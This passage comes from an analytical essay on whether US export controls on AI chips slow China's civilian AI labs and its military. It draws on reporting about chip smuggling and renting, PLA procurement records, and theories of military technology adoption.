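Amodei argued that smuggling has a natural limit, because a country can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. The value of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware falls between those figures. The Singapore company, which rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, acquired between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion of hardware from 2023, including more than 136,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). Nvidia says it stopped supplying Megaspeed in 2025. Bloomberg found that the company imported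 another $787 million of Nvidia chips afterwards, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026).

Singapore has investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia went elsewhere, and Malaysia opened its own inquiry, according to the Associated Press. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other firms on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion (filing quoted in ChinaTechNews, *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Its total purchases don't measure smuggling, because Chinese customers could often legally rent chips abroad before the November rule.

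Renting may have mattered more than smuggling for the best Chinese models. The White House said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. It also accused the company of distillation, which means querying another developer's model on a huge scale and training on the answers. Chris McGuire, who favours tighter controls, discusses both charges in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) and concludes that China is becoming more dependent on American technology. If the charges are true, K3 is good evidence both that Chinese labs still want American compute and that the United States was failing to keep it from them.

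### Did the controls push China towards self-sufficiency?

The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls have "supercharged" China's long effort to make its own chips. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. The target may be optimistic, because Ren was describing his own project to the leader whose support it needs.

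Defenders reply that Beijing wanted independence from foreign technology anyway, and the record supports them. Before the 2022 controls, the Communist Party had ordered government agencies and many state companies to remove foreign technology within three years. In 2020, Huawei was preparing to sell them AI chips made by TSMC when the first Trump administration cut off its access to the manufacturer. SMIC began producing 7-nanometre chips in July 2021.

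A government's wish for Chinese chips does not make private companies buy them. Before the controls, Chinese internet companies had little commercial reason to accept Huawei's weaker hardware and worse software. The controls gave them one, and each extra customer brings Huawei money and experience. Beijing's reluctance to let in the H20 and H200 shows that it now values this home market enough to turn down better chips. But that reluctance came after Washington had cut off supplies several times, so Beijing might not have done the same without the controls.

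The controls also denied Chinese factories equipment they needed. Industry sources told Allen that the Dutch company ASML was ready in early 2020 to ship China its extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits. It never did, and ASML's chief executive expects the ban to leave China 10 to 15 years behind. The controls have probably strengthened China's motive to make advanced chips while making it much harder to do so. The added difficulty outweighs the stronger motive for as long as Huawei's chips remain poor at training.

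### What the evidence can show without a counterfactual

Nobody knows how Chinese AI would have developed with free access to chips, so the seven-month lag does not measure what the controls achieved. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, so it has no baseline from before the first controls. Allen thinks that without the controls China might have overtaken the United States by now, noting that Chinese firms had previously been spending nearly as much on data centres as American firms. But Chinese labs might also have trailed for lack of money, even with free access to chips.

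Some accounts of what would happen without the controls are implausible. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* describes tens of millions of leading Nvidia chips suddenly flowing into China if the controls ended. That is more than Harithas projected the entire United States would have at the end of 2025, and Nvidia could not make enough chips even for its existing customers.

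Changes in buyers' behaviour are better evidence. While the H800 was legal, there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling. By early 2024, a few months after the 2023 rule banned it, large H100 smuggling operations were under way. The rule must therefore have denied Chinese companies something they valued highly. Together with Liang's complaints, this is good evidence that the controls made AI development in China more expensive, but it does not show how much better Chinese models would be without them.

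Among the controls' defenders, Allen expected them to hurt most in the next rounds of scaling, and Amodei expected the gap between American and Chinese computing clusters to grow greatly. By late 2026, Chinese models had not fallen further behind American ones. Either compute matters less to model quality than Allen and Amodei thought, or smuggling, renting and distillation have made up for the missing chips. McGuire's account supports the second explanation, and the November 2026 rule on remote access will partly test it. If rented American chips have kept Chinese labs close and BIS enforces the rule, the lag should start to grow some time after February 2027, when existing data centres reach their licensing deadline.

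## Does the Chinese military's ability to adopt AI matter more than its access to chips?

The last two premises are that civilian AI reaches the PLA and that better AI gives it more military power. Much of the public evidence on the first comes from procurement notices the PLA publishes to attract suppliers. Many list the chip or model a unit wants and what the unit would use it for.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

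In 2022 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 24 public contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had awarded in 2020. Nearly all of the 97 AI chips it could identify were American designs, from Nvidia, Intel, Xilinx or Microsemi. CSET found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips. It doubted that rules aimed at particular buyers could stop the trade and proposed limits based on a chip's technical features. BIS adopted such limits that October.

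The PLA kept seeking American-designed chips after the ban. In April 2026 CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory published McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which drew on thousands of AI-related PLA documents from the previous three years and found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware. In May 2025, for instance, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s for electromagnetic and infrared modelling. A 2024 request asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia's V100 or A100.

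WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, published a larger study, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), which analysed more than 3,800 military and government records involving 374 companies. According to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), military units sought Nvidia chips more than 500 times between 2019 and 2025. These units included some that simulate nuclear explosions, carry out cyberattacks and plan war games. One request was for four A100 servers that had to run a password-cracking program.

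The H200 has also reached a university with close military ties. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, has been on the Entity List since 2001. Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters, in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, that it bought two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). In January its cybersecurity school had rented two servers with eight H200s each to fine-tune AI models. Sixteen H200s provide only about 2% of the compute at which the November 2026 rule on remote access requires a licence.

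### What a procurement record proves

A request shows that a unit wanted a chip and often how it planned to use it, but not that a supplier delivered the chip, that the resulting system worked, or that any unit uses it in the field. Some of WireScreen's records also show that suppliers agreed to the military's terms, but they do not document delivery either. The records therefore cannot prove that American technology was equipping the Chinese military, although John Costello told The New York Times that the data showed this "directly and irrefutably."

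The university's purchase is better evidence of delivery, because Chinese public bodies must check that a supplier can fulfil an order before announcing the winner. But the university is not a PLA unit, and it bought the two chips for its management school. The records also contain little information about where the suppliers got their chips, so they do not show whether the January 2026 rule on the H200 made the purchase possible.

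McFaul and Bresnick show that PLA units kept asking for American chips. They contrast this with a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the PLA "simply can't rely" on such chips because of security concerns. They concede that their documents do not show how much the PLA uses the chips, and that many of the notices require domestic technology. That requirement is weak evidence of self-reliance, since Costello found that American chips were often disguised in procurement records inside "domestic" servers.

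Nvidia made a better argument in response to the WireScreen report. Its spokesman, John Rizzo, said that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA had requested, and that China had enough domestic chips for all its military needs "with millions to spare". The second claim is plausible, given Barath Harithas's projection that China would have 1.9 million Huawei chips by the end of 2025. But 100,000 chips is the scale for training a frontier model. The laboratory that asked for 16 H100s wanted to use finished models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, the larger of which has 70 billion parameters, and 16 are plenty for that. Rizzo's argument also doesn't explain why PLA units went to such trouble to find restricted chips if Huawei's were good enough.

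### Civilian models in military hands

In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek's R1 came out, a military unit in Anhui Province requested a cyber training system that could work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" functions. McFaul and Bresnick describe other requests that involved using DeepSeek to translate documents, analyse flight paths, control groups of unmanned vehicles and support psychological operations.

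Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents naming DeepSeek in the six months to October 2025. Private companies won most of the contracts. Reuters' *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* counted only a dozen PLA tenders naming DeepSeek and one naming Alibaba's Qwen, though its reporters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen. Both counts are tiny next to the roughly 25,000 notices that appear on the PLA's procurement platform every day.

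These documents support the third premise much better than the Intel case does, because they show the PLA seeking AI that civilian laboratories developed, partly on American chips. The Intel case showed only that hardware gets past the controls. It is less clear that military-civil fusion is responsible. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that state-owned companies still lead in AI-related defence procurement and that newer private suppliers also play a substantial role, though possibly not because of the policy. The PLA has little need of the policy to get DeepSeek's models, because anyone can download them.

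For the same reason, the PLA does not depend on Chinese laboratories alone. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges that the PLA and China's defence industry have very likely adapted both foreign and domestic language models for intelligence work. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, carried in July 2026 by The Citizen as *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*, found that military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Sunny Cheung, a Jamestown fellow quoted in TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*, thinks the researchers want to move the reasoning of expensive models into small ones that they control. Limits on chip exports do little to stop this kind of training.

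If the PLA uses civilian models, slowing civilian laboratories should slow the PLA. But the best Chinese models trail the leading models by only four to eight months, so the PLA can obtain models that would have been the world's best less than a year earlier. How much it gains depends on how well it can use them.

### Money and organisation

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, developed "adoption-capacity theory" to explain why some militaries exploit an innovation and others fail to. The first of its two factors is financial intensity, the cost of buying or building the technology. The second is organisational capital, which the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power* summarises as a military's capacity to change its recruiting, training and operations as the technology requires.

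Aircraft carriers show why both matter. The Royal Navy invented the carrier, but it was so committed to battleships that it at first wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for their guns. The United States and Japan were less committed to battleships and realised that a carrier could be a mobile airfield that struck on its own. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to operate carriers in this way and failed, even though it had the money and the naval experts, according to Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of Horowitz's book. Like Britain, it lacked an organisation suited to using the technology.

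In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) applied the theory to AI. He argued that even if the United States, China and Russia reached similar basic AI capacity, military power would depend mostly on how they used it. AI that processes drone footage is relatively easy to adopt because it leaves existing jobs and hierarchies alone. Replacing a few expensive crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones is much harder because it threatens the pilots who run an air force.

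Critics of the controls can use this argument, but Horowitz did not dismiss compute. He wrote that the more hardware a military algorithm needs, the higher the barrier to entry, so his financial factor depends partly on access to hardware. China can afford Nvidia's chips at the market price, so the controls work by raising the real cost through middlemen, delays and weaker substitutes. They affect only the financial factor, not his other one.

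He expected algorithms to need far less computing power to run than to train, which would let them spread easily as software. That is still true of a small model that recognises targets, but not of a large language model that thousands of staff officers use at once.

### Ding's case for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology first. In his view, countries gain most from general-purpose technologies such as electricity and AI by spreading them through the whole economy. This takes decades and depends more on having many competent engineers than a few brilliant ones.

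*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) extends the argument to armed forces. Militaries used electricity for searchlights, gun control, telegraphs and radio, and relied on civilian industry for the equipment and skills. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but its electrical industry was weak, so its military never exploited electricity as fully as Britain's did. Ding and Dafoe argue that acquiring one electric generator does not electrify a military, and that countries with strong civilian industries may keep their advantage for a long time. They were responding to Horowitz, who had suggested that commercial AI might spread quickly and narrow the gap between militaries.

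Ding's (2023) main evidence on China, in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, is a comparison of the country's inventiveness with its record of spreading new technology. Ding divided the indicators in a 2020 innovation index into two groups and averaged each country's world rankings within each group.

| Measure in Ding's testimony | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
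| Average world ranking, innovation | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average world ranking, diffusion | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference, 2020–21 | 29 | 159 |

He also noted that more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate.

These figures concern the civilian economy. Ding told the senators that his testimony was mainly about economic growth and had "less bearing" on military power, where a focus on innovation might be justified. *Engines of Power* connects the economic argument to military power, but it relies mostly on the history of one technology.

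The figures also predate the spread of large language models. The testimony repeated a judgement that Chinese language models were "years, not months" behind, which later tests contradicted. More recent work suggests that China may be getting better at diffusion too. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models let Chinese factories, logistics networks and robot makers adopt AI cheaply. Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers care more about applying AI than about building artificial general intelligence. That priority doesn't prove that adoption has improved, but the diffusion deficit Ding described may be smaller than it was in 2020.

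The theory does give some support to the country-wide ban. If a military draws its AI from civilian industry, holding back that industry weakens the military, even if the military itself uses no Nvidia chips. But the effect would take decades to appear, which would give China time to improve its own chips.

### Can the PLA absorb what it buys?

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reviewed more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. But most of the budgets were small, many deadlines were only three to six months away, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system. The PLA seems to be running a lot of cheap experiments to find out what works. Probasco and colleagues could not tell how many of the requests had led to systems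 the PLA adopted.

The PLA wants AI that helps commanders make decisions partly because its leaders do not fully trust their officers' judgement. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) describes the officer corps as weak and inexperienced, and reports that Chinese strategists fear the chain of command would be too slow in a fast-moving war. AI could speed up decisions, but it is less likely to make up for poor judgement, because an officer who cannot make a good plan may not recognise a bad one proposed by AI.

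Chinese military researchers also have doubts about the technology. According to the Jamestown Foundation, some found that DeepSeek's V3 could give unstable advice, including over-aggressive target assignments. Defence institutes reported in their evaluations that response times varied, results were hard to reproduce when networks were under stress, and the test samples were too small to be statistically reliable. Others worried about data leaks and manipulation. The shortage of combat data makes these problems harder to fix, because nobody can properly test a model for a kind of war the PLA has not fought.

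Skill shortages and procurement rules are further obstacles. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding lists a shortage of skills among the reasons China struggles to spread AI, and the PLA has to compete for the same skilled workers. Many PLA procurement notices also require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out new companies.

The Pentagon also struggles to adopt new technology. Horowitz's examples of resistance were mainly American, including an Air Force run by fighter pilots that was slow to invest in drones, and the military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could land itself on a carrier. The Pentagon's procurement is more open to start-ups than the PLA's, thanks to bodies such as the Defense Innovation Unit, and it already has a decision-support system, Maven. The American military is also interested in downloadable models, in its case OpenAI's,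 according to a summary on the page for CSET's *The AI arms race's sneakiest tactic* (2026). But in February 2026 Probasco and colleagues still urged the Pentagon to reform its procurement and warned that better American models would not guarantee better deployment. Jake Sullivan may be right that the PLA is better placed to adopt AI quickly, but notices for prototypes are not enough to confirm it.

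### When would fewer chips mean less capability?

How much the controls matter depends on how access to compute combines with the Chinese military's ability to put it to use (absorption). The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. Access and absorption are each scored from 0 to 100, and the controls cut access from 100 to 60. In one version, military capability equals the lower of the two scores. In the other, it equals their product divided by 100, which keeps it on the same scale.

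| Illustration | Access | Absorption | Capability if the scarcer factor decides | Capability if the factors multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Controls | 60 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| No controls, better absorption | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Controls, better absorption | 60 | 80 | 60 | 48 |

With absorption at 40, the controls have no effect if capability depends only on the scarcer factor, because the PLA could not have used the extra chips. If the factors multiply, the controls reduce its capability by 40%. In the lower half of the table, where absorption rises to 80, the controls reduce capability from 80 to 60 even if only the scarcer factor counts. Controls that appear to have no effect today could therefore start to matter as the PLA gets better at absorbing AI.

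The WireScreen records suggest that some units were already limited more by access to chips than by their ability to use them. Costello told The New York Times that the controls slowed purchases and that the military took about a year to adapt. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belongs to the PLA's cyber force, failed to complete some purchases of American AI technology and had to advertise them again in another form. Other buyers lowered their technical requirements. Units with more chips than they could use would have had little reason to make these changes. For the many small trials in CSET's data, the military's ability to adopt AI is more likely to be the limit.

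Large-scale adoption also needs compute. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that demand for chips to train and deploy models has exceeded many manufacturers' forecasts. Bresnick expects a lack of advanced hardware to limit how widely the PLA can deploy AI, except in many uses of computer vision. If he is right, better training and organisation would increase the PLA's demand for chips, so access to them would still matter.

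Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute disagrees, arguing in The Washington Times (2026) that finished models can run on less advanced chips if there are enough of them, and that China is now short mainly of reliable electricity, data centres and organisational skill. One of the largest private suppliers of AI hardware to the PLA already builds its machines around Huawei chips, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The government can also give the PLA first claim on whatever chips China has. A national shortage would then hurt Chinese internet companies long before it hurt the military, and would affect the PLA mostly through the quality of the models those companies produce.

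That indirect route makes civilian compute more important to the PLA than its own small orders suggest. Borrowing finished models spares the PLA from building a frontier laboratory, one of the hardest parts of adoption. It still has to connect the models to its own data, test them and train people to use them.

Defenders of the controls can also accept that organisation matters more and still prefer to act on chips, because Washington can control chip exports but not the quality of the PLA's officers. This is reasonable, but restricting chips achieves little when they are not the scarce factor, as the first two rows of the table show. Washington can also do a great deal to influence how well its own military adopts AI. Bresnick calls the controls "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time", and on that view their military value depends largely on how the Pentagon uses the time.
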